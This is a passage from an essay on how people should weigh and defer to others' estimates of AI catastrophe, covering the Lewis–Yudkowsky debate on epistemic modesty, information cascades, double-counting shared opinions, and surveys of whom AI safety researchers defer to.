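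The next premise, symmetry, is that the right probability given certain evidence can't depend on who has that evidence. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, including that he is as likely as Beatrice to be the one who is missing something, so he should say 60% too. He already used the shape of the leaves to reach 80%, so if he moves back up from 60% because he feels it gives him a reason the outsider lacks, he counts it twice.

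Lewis then extends the argument to larger groups. If people's errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as one guess. People who know much more than the rest deserve more weight. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and someone who can see the clock doesn't need to average it with the sundial. His practical rule is to find the experts on a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

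It isn't obvious who the experts on AI catastrophe are. Engineers know how the systems work, forecasters know how to state probabilities, and safety researchers know the arguments. Lewis concedes that choosing the right group and allowing for how much its members copied each other can take so much judgement that modesty begins to look like working out the answer yourself.

Averaging also fails when people have seen different evidence. Lewis gives an example from the late computer scientist Hal Finney, in which two people estimate the chance that two hidden coins both landed heads. Each has seen a different coin, and each reports 50%. The average is 50%, but the right answer is 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. People who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so they are more like Adam and Beatrice, though a researcher with unpublished results is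 more like someone who has seen one of the coins.

Lewis also worried that a community of perfectly modest people would never discover anything. He recommended that people develop and argue for their own views while privately accepting that the consensus is more likely to be right. He suspected that some people can't do this, and that people who do groundbreaking work may have to be overconfident. For them he imagined a division of labour, in which eccentric geniuses find new considerations and well-calibrated people weigh them. He thought the rationalist and effective altruist communities were doing something much worse by dismissing outside experts too easily while showing what *In defence of epistemic modesty* calls "fawning obeisance" to a few thinkers of their own.

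### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky published the opposite view that autumn in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. One chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, discusses economics bloggers who thought the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake. A modest reader would suppose that the bank's economists had good reasons the bloggers couldn't see, such as Japan's ageing population or its enormous public debt. Yudkowsky thought people should examine each case, form a view of where experts are likely to go wrong, and check that view against what happens.

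Yudkowsky's main complaint is that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. A crank and someone who has spent years studying common biases and practising calibration both think their own methods are unusually good. A strict rule of modesty would have both of them estimate their reliability from the average of everyone who thinks this. Yudkowsky applies the same rule to sleep. Because many dreamers believe they are awake, he reckons the rule would have you give yourself about a one-in-three chance of being asleep now. He considers this absurd, since you can use what you notice when awake even if a dreamer could not.

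Yudkowsky also asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do, and was told "Just no." Yudkowsky concluded that even modest people decide for themselves when to stop deferring. Lewis has a better answer, at least in theory. He gives theism a 10% chance, after discounting believers who took their faith from one another and giving more weight to well-informed people. But Lewis has to choose the size of each discount himself, so a weaker version of Yudkowsky's point still holds.

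Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent a couple of months writing a script to help local discussion groups teach their members to ignore sunk costs. His colleague Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and still thought they should get some volunteers and improvise a session. The script failed badly. He had the more impressive record of teaching such things at the time, so a rule of deferring to the better reputation would have favoured him. Afterwards he became reluctant to disagree with Salamon once she had heard him out, and he treats Bostrom similarly. He learned whom to trust by losing arguments to them, which a newcomer who has met neither Salamon nor Bostrom can't do.

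A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, warns that readers who look for signs that a field is broken will always find some. Yudkowsky also said that he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw modest people outperform everyone else. One reader thought that modest people already had, because in forecasting tournaments a careful average of many forecasts beats almost every individual. Another replied that the same tournaments regularly identify "superforecasters", who do better than most people year after year and would be foolish to give everyone equal weight. Lewis can accept both findings, since he gives skilled people more weight, but the tournaments could identify those people only because their forecasts could be checked against the answers.

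In the comments on his own essay, Lewis credited the rationalist community with one big success, taking AI seriously before most other people did, and little else. But being early does little to show whether the chance of catastrophe is 15% or 95%.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

A beginner who faces two experts with opposite views needs a way to choose between them. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who worked on knowledge and testimony, described five kinds of evidence she could use. He wasn't writing about AI, and each kind is harder to use on catastrophe estimates than on most subjects.

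A layperson choosing between two experts can start with their arguments. Even if she can't follow the technical details, she can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. This is easier in AI safety because its leading figures argue publicly in writing, so she can read Christiano's reply next to Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities". But a good debater can seem more knowledgeable than he is, and Yudkowsky has spent decades writing for a wide audience.

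A non-expert can also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman warned that extra supporters add no evidence if they would have agreed whatever the truth was, as a guru's followers would. If ten researchers copied their estimates from Yudkowsky, she has no more evidence than his estimate alone provides.

Credentials may help in deciding how much weight an expert deserves, as may the judgement of people who know the expert's work. Hinton has much stronger academic credentials than Yudkowsky, but he earned them by making neural networks work, which takes different skills from predicting what they will do to humanity. Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah all know Yudkowsky's work well but disagree about how far to trust him.

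Goldman's fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to play down the danger, while people who have built a career on warning about it have a reason to play it up. A beginner can't easily tell which bias is larger. She learns more when people speak against their own interest, as the Anthropic researcher who gave a figure above 10% may have done.

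Goldman thought track record might be the most useful evidence for a beginner deciding which expert to trust. A beginner who doesn't understand an astronomer's methods can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. To judge someone's forecasts of AI catastrophe, she has to rely on their forecasts about other things, such as nanotechnology or mathematics contests, and guess how much of the skill carries over.

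A beginner can still use these tests to spot an expert who ignores every objection or is wrong about nearly everything, but she can't easily use them to choose among serious people who give very different numbers. In *Knowing Our Limits*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that amateurs can easily find evidence that they are bad at judging which side of an expert dispute is more reliable, so they should become less confident in their own view unless they have some special reason to trust the experts who agree with them. A beginner who follows this advice won't adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty or an equally confident dismissal of the danger, but she could reasonably end up almost anywhere in between.

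### Ngo, Garfinkel and Shah

Ngo thought that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he voted against *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He called it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than anyone else who is smart and has spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. In his view, a few people produce most of the important new ideas, and hindsight makes it hard to see how much worse other people would have done in Yudkowsky's place. He called a mixed track record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground, which he considered very different from forecasting next year's events.

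He also worried that searching for errors rewards people who defer to others. People who publish their independent impressions make more mistakes that others can see than people who first adjust towards everyone else's views. If readers therefore trust the cautious people more, they defer to people who are themselves deferring, and those who came up with the ideas lose influence.

Garfinkel replied that he had questioned Yudkowsky's probabilities, not his inventiveness. He thought the community had largely settled whether to take AI risk seriously, and that by 2022 its members mainly needed to know how likely a catastrophe was, so the difference between 5% and 99% mattered a great deal.

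Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still give his views a lot of weight. He also wanted them to defer to a whole worldview, because a person's answers to different questions depend on each other. For example, a donor who accepts Yudkowsky's view that AI is by far the greatest danger might move all her money to AI safety. But Ngo believed Yudkowsky also saw little chance of money helping, so a donor who adopted only his view of the danger could do something Yudkowsky would consider useless.

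Shah thought Ngo's position made sense mainly for researchers. Someone looking for new ideas needs to know which ones to take seriously, but someone who has to spend a budget this year needs numbers. One of Shah's examples was whether donors should move nearly all biosecurity funding into AI. A biosecurity project that stops a disease from wiping out humanity makes a lasting difference only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance of AI doom is 99.99%, humanity survives AI in only one case out of 10,000, which reduces the project's value by a factor of 10,000. Shah put the chance below 50%, which reduces it by less than a factor of two.

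The size of this gap depends on a figure that may not have been Yudkowsky's real estimate. Shah had heard the 99.99% only second-hand. A commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate was closer to 95%, and that 99.99% was his estimate assuming no "miracles", meaning that none of his claims proves too pessimistic. At 95%, the project's value falls by a factor of only 20, which makes it worth 500 times as much as at 99.99%. A track record like Yudkowsky's could not show which of the two numbers a reader should adopt.

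The gap also shrinks for a reader who defers only in part. If she gives 30% of the weight to someone who says 99.99% and the rest to people who say 50%, her own estimate is about 65%. The biosecurity project then loses a factor of 2.9, compared with 2 if she had ignored the pessimist. For the project to lose a factor of 100, she would have to give the pessimist about 98% of the weight. Shah's largest number therefore applies to people who defer almost completely.

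### Why Ngo's gap came out small

Ngo tried to show that extra deference would change little in another of Shah's examples, an organisation dedicated to helping Yudkowsky work better. He assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are correct. He supposed that Yudkowsky would give those claims a 90% chance, while Ngo would give them 10%. Someone who deferred entirely to Yudkowsky would then value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who deferred entirely to Ngo.

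But neither Garfinkel nor Ngo was proposing to defer entirely to anyone. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence and gave the result 30% of the weight. He assumed for simplicity that all other safety researchers shared his own 10%:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

A reader who gives Yudkowsky no special weight stays at roughly 0.1, so deferring to him about doubles the organisation's estimated value. Ngo thought a factor of two should rarely change a grant decision in a field as uncertain as AI alignment.

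The result is small largely because the doubters begin at 10%. If they began at 1%, the same deference would raise the figure to 14.2%, a factor of 14. If they began at 20%, it would rise by a factor of less than 1.4. Later in the exchange, Ngo raised his own figure to 15 or 20%, which would make the gap even smaller.

He also assumed that everyone agrees on how much good the organisation would do if Yudkowsky is right. Shah called this a crazy way to compare projects and gave an example from global health. If one person is 70% sure that the case for treating children for parasitic worms is sound and another is 50% sure, they could still differ by more than a factor of 1.4 on the value of funding treatment compared with giving poor families cash, because they may also disagree about how much good each programme does.

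Shah therefore compared the organisation with all other alignment research. In Shah's reconstruction, Yudkowsky thought that with more energy and better project management he might reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, while the rest of the field, even with full funding, could reduce it by at most 0.01 points. This would make the organisation 1,000 times as important as everything else. Shah considered it 10 to 100 times less important. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

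If Shah's reconstruction is right, Ngo's arithmetic doesn't apply to the example. A doubter might think that the organisation would reduce the risk by 0.1 of a point and the rest of the field by 5 points, which makes the organisation one-fiftieth as important. If she cuts Yudkowsky's supposed ten points to five for overconfidence and then gives his view 30% of the weight, her estimate for the organisation rises to 1.57 points and her estimate for the rest of the field falls to 3.5. The organisation is then nearly half as important as the rest of the field, a 22-fold increase.

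Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical reading list of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah would give it more than 50%. Although those figures are at least fifty times apart, someone who starts at 50% and gives Yudkowsky 30% of the weight would drop only to about 35%. A thinker with 30% of the weight can lower a project's estimated value by at most 30% by calling it worthless, but there is no limit on how much he can raise another project's by calling it enormously valuable. Deference therefore changes a decision most when the thinker strongly favours something that everyone else ignores.

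Small changes can matter too when a choice could do harm. A commenter with grantmaking experience pointed out that every available strategy in nuclear policy might itself lead to war, and that people working on AI alignment sometimes push in opposite directions. If a policy's benefits and dangers are nearly equal, halving either one can change whether the policy is good or bad. Ngo answered that, at least in alignment, people who want to do good should avoid such policies and find something with a clearer benefit. A donor can often do that, but a government can't if it has to choose some nuclear policy.

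### Mixing numbers and mixing worldviews

In another discussion on the EA Forum, Ngo gave an example of how averaging can mislead even when nobody is overconfident. In it, you have a plan you think has a 90% chance of working and would then earn $1,000. Experts, whom you trust as much as yourself, think it has a 10% chance and would earn $100. Averaging the probabilities gives 50% and averaging the payoffs gives $550, so the plan seems to be worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, which averages to $455.

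The $180 is missing because averaging the probabilities and the payoffs separately ignores a connection between them. The view on which the plan is likely to work is also the view on which it pays well. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance here is 0.4 × $450, or $180.

The example doesn't support Ngo's conclusion that all-things-considered probabilities are rarely a good guide to action. The overall chance that the plan works is 50%, but it is a mistake to multiply that by $550. If the plan works, your view is nine times as likely to have been right as the experts', so you should expect a payoff of $910 in that case, and the expected value is half of that, or $455. The researcher Ngo was debating made the same point about a corner of something sticking out of the ground,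 which might be a treasure chest or a boulder. You may think a chest would be easier to dig up, and that only a chest would be worth digging up, but you can still value the attempt with ordinary probabilities.

Ngo developed his alternative in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (13 July 2022). He gives an example in which averaging advisers' estimates of probability and value separately makes a plan look too good. One adviser thinks you will probably get into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but regret going, and another thinks you would love it but have almost no chance of getting in. Averaging separately gives a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, yet both advisers would tell you not to put much effort into applying.

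Ngo grants that you can avoid this mistake by averaging the advisers' final verdicts on a plan. But he thinks that people usually average beliefs one at a time, and that final verdicts are hard to average too. One adviser may measure success in cultural change and another in technical results, with no common unit. Or one adviser may describe an outcome so valuable that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything the others care about.

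Ngo therefore proposes combining the advisers' advice instead of their beliefs. You first estimate how useful each worldview's advice is likely to be, partly from its track record. You then look for an overall plan that gives each worldview the most influence over the decisions that matter most by its own standards. Ngo pictures a parliament in which trusted worldviews have more votes and can save them for the issues they consider crucial. If two worldviews recommend different ways to spend a budget, it can be split between them, and half the money will usually achieve much more than half of what the full budget would by each worldview's standards.

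Ngo would judge a thinker's track record mainly by whether past predictions were new and pointed in the right direction, and much less by whether the exact percentages were right. A person who says "don't believe extreme claims" will nearly always be right, but the few times he is wrong may be the ones that matter most. Another person may be far too confident and still rank the options correctly. For example, someone who gives a new technology a 90% chance of arriving within ten years will probably recommend preparing for it, as will someone who gives it a 50% chance.

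Shah accepted the parliament as a reasonable model but thought that people still had to judge the advisers somehow, and that the best evidence might be the hardest to get. The two men scored some possible signs of a good adviser out of ten. Shah scored how easy each sign is to judge, and both scored how well they thought it predicts the good that a person's future advice will do.

| Sign of a good adviser | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link to future good (Shah) | Link to future good (Ngo) |
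|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A coherent worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Past advice that would have worked well | 1 | 7 | not scored |

These scores are only impressions, but they show that the two agree about beliefs and disagree mainly about coherence. Ngo thought the largest achievements often need a strong, coherent view. Shah replied that nearly everyone considered an expert is already coherent, and that many wrong worldviews are coherent too. On past advice, Ngo thought Yudkowsky was an easy case, because he persuaded people to start working on alignment much earlier. Shah thought the effect was probably good but wasn't sure how large it was, since other writers might have brought people into the field anyway. Shah had also heard several machine-learning researchers speak of something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and worried that some people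 dismiss AI risk because they find Yudkowsky off-putting.

In theory, if you fully trust someone's beliefs, you should also take their advice. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and Salow, 2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of your own, and proves that this is equivalent to always expecting their estimates to be more accurate than yours. Ngo can separate good advice from accurate beliefs because he doesn't defer to Yudkowsky on every decision. He trusts Yudkowsky about which problems to work on, but not about how likely they are to kill everyone.

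Ngo also argued that the exact weight of each worldview matters less in his parliament, since the worldviews' representatives can trade influence over things they care little about. Shah disagreed, because acting on any worldview takes money and people. If a community raises Yudkowsky's share from 10% to 20%, it sends twice as many newcomers to MIRI's fellowships and fewer to everyone else's. Ngo replied that the extra money would change little in AI alignment, because nobody knew how to use more of it. He agreed that moving people would matter, but he thought people should mostly act on their own strong views and defer much less than donors.

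A reader on LessWrong raised a different objection to the proposal. He thought that worldviews usually involve strong claims about only a few things, so people can often combine them without averaging or voting. Economics and biology fit together well, for instance, because each covers little of the other's subject. Where two worldviews clash, at least one must fail to apply, and he wanted people to find out which and why. Until then, he thought they should accept that there is a contradiction and that they don't know where the error lies. He argued that Ngo was treating each thinker as a black box that gives advice, and so discarding the details that could show which worldview fails.

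Ngo answered that some worldviews conflict even where they make few detailed predictions. An environmentalist who knows little economics and a free-market enthusiast who knows little ecology may each be confident that the facts will support their side. Yudkowsky makes no strong prediction about most individual parts of the alignment problem, but he claims that no combination of them will solve it, while Christiano and many others think that some combination will. Ngo agreed that people should examine the reasoning behind a worldview when they can, but his method is for people who have to act before they have finished doing so. By the end of the exchange, the critic thought that the two might not really disagree.

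### Which decisions suit which rule

Ngo's approach works best when people can divide their effort or money among several ideas. A research field can have some members pursue an idea with only a 10% chance of being right, and if the idea could be very valuable, it hardly matters whether the true chance is 5% or 20%. Few people come up with such ideas, so someone choosing what to read or work on has good reason to give Yudkowsky extra attention, however badly calibrated he may be. A large donor can similarly give each worldview a share of the budget, though Shah is right that the size of the shares then matters.

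Garfinkel's approach is better for decisions that depend directly on the probability and can't be divided. If Hanna, the researcher from the earlier example, is deciding whether to stop saving for a pension, she needs to know how likely she is to be alive at 65. A 15% chance of catastrophe before then gives a very different answer from 95%, and Yudkowsky's originality doesn't help her choose between them. The same is true of donors considering abandoning biosecurity, or a government considering an expensive halt to AI development. They should give the most weight to people whose probabilities they have reason to believe, even if those people got most of their ideas from Yudkowsky.

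## How borrowed opinions come to look like independent agreement

A reader weighing other people's estimates needs to know how many were reached independently. Ten researchers who each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 60% may have reached that figure separately, or nine may have taken it from the tenth. An outsider sees the same ten numbers in both cases, even if everyone is honest. In the early 1990s economists worked out how sensible people can come to copy one another this way, and how often the whole group will then be wrong.

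### How an information cascade forms

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices because it is reasonable, and their own evidence never becomes public. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a simple case in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Suppose researchers are deciding whether to join a new research programme, which is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each privately runs a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their test results.

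Ann goes first and has only her own test, so she joins if the result is good. Bob can tell her result from her choice. If she joined and his result is good, he joins too. If she joined and his result is bad, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If Ann and Bob have both joined, Carol, who goes third, knows that Ann's result was good and that Bob's probably was, though he may have tossed a coin. Even if her own result is bad, she should think there is a 57% chance that the programme is worthwhile, so she joins. Dan, who is next, knows that Carol would have joined whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and he joins too. Everyone after him does the same, even if all their tests come out bad.

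If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out, and Carol decides as if she were first. But choices rarely keep cancelling out for long. The table shows the chance that the researchers have locked onto an answer after a given number of them have chosen.

| Researchers who have chosen | Locked onto the right answer | Not yet locked | Locked onto the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 21.0% | 19.5% |
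| 4 | 72.0% | 4.4% | 23.6% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 0.9% | 24.5% |
| Very many | 75.3% | 0% | 24.7% |

The last row comes from a formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive. If each test is right with probability *p*, the chance of eventually locking onto the right answer is

*p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

which for *p* = 0.7 is 1.19 / 1.58, or 75.3%. About a quarter of such groups therefore settle on the wrong answer, however many people join them. If 11 researchers instead ran their tests and voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. Even three independent voters would be right 78% of the time, which is slightly better than a thousand people watching one another.

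Copying still makes sense for each person, because 75% is better than the 70% they would manage alone. But the people who come later learn less than they would have if the early researchers had followed their own tests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, mentions patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

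A group can become less accurate when the first person to decide is slightly better informed than the rest. If Ann goes first and her test is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time, Bob should copy Ann whatever his own test shows, and so should everyone after him. The whole group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if Ann were no better than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ann fashion leaders, and think that novices often follow an experienced person in this way. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their elders.

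A little overconfidence can help a group. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that his test is slightly better than Ann's, and everyone else knows that he is wrong. He now always follows his own result instead of sometimes tossing a coin, so Carol can tell exactly what both results were. This raises the group's chance of reaching the right answer from 75% to 81%. The example illustrates, on a small scale, Lewis's idea that a community may need some people who trust themselves too much.

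Cascades are also fragile because, however many people have joined, their agreement rests on the first few tests, and everyone in the model knows this. One new public result, even one slightly weaker than a single person's test, can make people consider their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades, in which nobody is afraid to disagree, with groups that punish dissenters, where conformity grows stronger as more people join. If researchers repeat a senior figure's estimate only because they think that person probably knows better, a modest amount of new evidence should change what they say, but if they are worried about their standing, they may change their minds without saying so.

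### Graded estimates and shared reasons

Ann and Bob could only join or stay out, whereas a catastrophe estimate can be any number from 0 to 100%. If Ann had announced that she was 70% sure, Bob would have announced 84% if his result agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't. Carol could then have worked out what both tests showed, so no one's evidence would have been lost. When people can choose from a continuous range, they generally converge on the right answer.

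People often round their estimates, though, and rounding can hide as much of what they know as a yes-or-no choice does. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who can answer only 0, 50% or 100% and are penalized by the square of their error. Someone whose test leaves her 70% sure of one outcome should expect a penalty of 0.3 for answering 0 or 100%, whichever is closer to her view, and 0.25 for answering 50%. She therefore says 50% whatever her test showed, and the people after her learn nothing from her answer. Many decisions that depend on catastrophe estimates, such as whether to change careers, are also yes-or-no.

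Carol also had the advantage of knowing exactly how Ann and Bob made their decisions. People who hear only Hanna's 25% can't work backwards to her evidence in this way.

The comparison with 11 independent voters also overstates how much independent thought would help in this field. Each voter had run a separate test, but people who have read the same arguments about AI risk would share many errors even if none of them deferred to anyone.

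Unlike Ann and Bob, people in the field also give each other reasons. If everyone could see everyone else's test results, the group would eventually settle on the right answer. This is a good argument for the forums, where Yudkowsky, Christiano and others publish their reasoning at length. But someone can repeat a reason without having checked it. Commenting on Sam Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), Emrik argued that when somebody gives technical reasons for a forecast of when AGI will arrive, listeners may believe they are judging the reasons while using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker also may not know the counterarguments, or may not mention them. Clarke admitted to having made this mistake many times.

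Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, tried to trace a prediction to its source. In about 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said many smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning. The prediction came true about a year later, but Gaensbauer still thought more people needed to understand how Hassabis had arrived at it. His story fits the model, in which three out of four cascades end on the right answer. The dozen people had chosen a good source, but anyone who counted their views as separate forecasts would have been too confident.

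### Counting one piece of evidence five times

Everyone in the simple model avoids this error. Before running her own test, a researcher who has watched the first 999 people join should be only 75% sure that the programme is worthwhile, because she knows that nearly all of them were copying. If she mistook just the first ten choices for independent test results, she would be 99.98% sure.

The same mistake can make a moderate catastrophe estimate extreme. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate, or odds of 1 to 9. She then reads an essay containing evidence that is three times as likely to exist if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. She multiplies her odds by this likelihood ratio of three to get 3 to 9, or 25%. Four colleagues then tell her that they are worried too. All four got their opinion from the same essay, but she treats each as a new piece of evidence of the same strength.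 Her estimate rises to 50%, 75%, 90%, and finally 96%.

She would make the same mistake among optimists. If the essay had been reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of one third, it should have lowered her estimate from 10% to 3.6%. Counting it five times would have lowered her estimate to below 0.05%. An office where everyone has absorbed one hopeful person's argument can therefore become unreasonably calm, just as another office can become unreasonably frightened.

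The four colleagues' agreement still deserves some weight. They may have compared the essay with its rivals, or looked for holes and found none. Most people who defer are at least a little more discriminating than the guru's followers in Goldman's example. If each colleague's agreement deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the reader should end up at about 41%, which is well above 25% but much closer to it than to 96%. To choose the right ratio, she has to find out what each colleague checked.

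Experiments suggest that people seldom make this adjustment. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four hopeful articles, each citing a different expert, and one gloomy article. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four hopeful ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one hopeful and one gloomy article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

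People who read about four hopeful experts gave ratings 15 points higher than people who read only one article on each side. But a single expert quoted four times raised the ratings by 13 points, and the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most participants could later pick out which experts the articles had cited, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

Readers might reasonably assume that journalists check their experts, which would make four articles about one expert better evidence than one article. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, in which every essay in favour contained the same six facts. Four sources raised agreement by 12 points and one repeated source by 11. In a further experiment, asking people about the sources before they gave their ratings made little difference. People treated one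 repeated source much like several independent ones, even just after saying that several independent sources are more believable. They discounted repetition when the claims concerned something a person could see directly, such as an event with witnesses.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, also found that many people double-count related information, so their beliefs swing too far when stories are retold. The strength of this tendency varied a lot between people and depended heavily on complexity. AI safety researchers may do better than the public, since they argue about information cascades by name. But their task is also harder, because a colleague who says "I'm at about 60%" over lunch usually doesn't name the people who influenced that estimate, whereas the invented articles printed each expert's name to look like a blue link.

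### Whom people said they followed in 2022

Clarke suspected that this was happening to forecasts of AGI. Many people could give a date when asked, but few seemed to have worked one out for themselves. Clarke feared that people were treating each other's dates as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". The community might then think it had more or less settled the question because its members kept hearing the same answers. People who often talked to each other might also converge on a date for no good reason, although Clarke thought it could be useful for different groups to do serious work on different assumptions. Clarke suggested that discussions of p(doom) had the same problem.

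In October 2022, Clarke ran an open survey asking people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about AI timelines. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered, and Clarke (2023) published the results the following March in *Deference on AI timelines*.

The two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own inside view or independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had written a report, known as "bio anchors", that estimated when powerful AI would arrive by comparing the computing power it would need with that of biological systems such as the brain. The next four were Christiano, Yudkowsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did. Each came up roughly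 twice as often as anyone below the four. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the overall pattern stayed the same.

Some of the people named had also influenced each other or relied on similar arguments. Clarke therefore put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report in one group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have consulted only one school of thought.

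These results partly support Clarke's suspicion. Apart from "myself", a handful of people received much of the deference, but Clarke had expected less variety in the names and fewer people to name themselves. Clarke thought the people named less often probably deferred to those named more often, which would mean there was more deference than the answers showed. Some respondents may also have said "myself" because having an inside view is prestigious. One respondent thought they might have done this when they really had confusion, some strong intuitions, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. This respondent suspected they had picked up Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts this way, though they would have given both less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

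The survey has serious limits. The respondents chose to take part, so they probably don't represent the forums, let alone the whole field. Clarke didn't ask how much weight they gave each person, so the results don't distinguish a respondent who copied Cotra's date from one who moved slightly towards it. Respondents may also have differed on what counts as deferring. And Clarke asked only when AGI would arrive. Someone could easily trust Cotra about dates and Yudkowsky about danger, so the results don't show whose catastrophe estimates people borrow.

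Opinions can also become alike because people dismiss the same outsiders. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called this "anti-deference" in a comment on Clarke's original post. His example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that current methods can't produce AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, people there might respond to his doubts by expecting AGI even sooner. A survey of whom people trust would not detect this effect.

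### The 2026 survey of leaders in the field

A later survey did ask about catastrophe. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

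The question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and some respondents separated the two. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, though this person thought such a future might not be bad. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. Some of the spread in their estimates may therefore reflect different readings of the question.

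The wide range is good evidence that these people were not all copying one thinker. If everyone had followed Yudkowsky, few answers would be near 5%, and if everyone had followed someone with a low estimate, few would be near 95%. But the 59 judgements may still not be independent, because different people may have followed different leaders. If the respondents are equally accurate on average and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3, the average of all 59 answers is only about as accurate as the average of three independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about as accurate as the average of nine. Nobody has measured the correlation, so we can infer little from the number of respondents about how reliable their average is.

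Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the people most central to those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers believed. Kulveit called the effect an echo chamber and guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

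Kulveit's two complaints apply to different results. The memos promoted work on the danger that a few people might use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the community to spend more on that danger, an opinion they could have picked up from the reading list. Kulveit didn't say that the memos had pushed the catastrophe estimates in any direction. How the organisers chose their guests could affect both results, because people who think the danger is tiny seldom become leaders in efforts to reduce it. Emrik had given an example of this kind of selection in a comment under Clarke's post. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of respondents in a broad survey of philosophers, presumably partly because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

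An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards certain ideas, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk. The organiser also agreed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had stressed the danger of people seizing power with AI, and that some attendees had read this material before answering. But the organisers had begun ranking memos by attendees' votes soon after opening the memo website, and some of the memos they first recommended proved less popular than others. The organiser thought that many respondents had formed their opinions well before the event and that many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have complete data on this. If the organisers know when each person answered and when each memo appeared, they could test Kulveit's suspicion by comparing early answers with late ones.

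Another commenter cared less about the average guest than about whether the most prominent critics of the prevailing view were invited. The commenter named five schools of thought that Kulveit's 30% might leave out, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of them had decent representation. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what a neutral panel would say, but it is a useful record of what one influential part of the field believed in early 2026, and it shows that even this part was far from agreement.

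### Working on decision theory because Yudkowsky did

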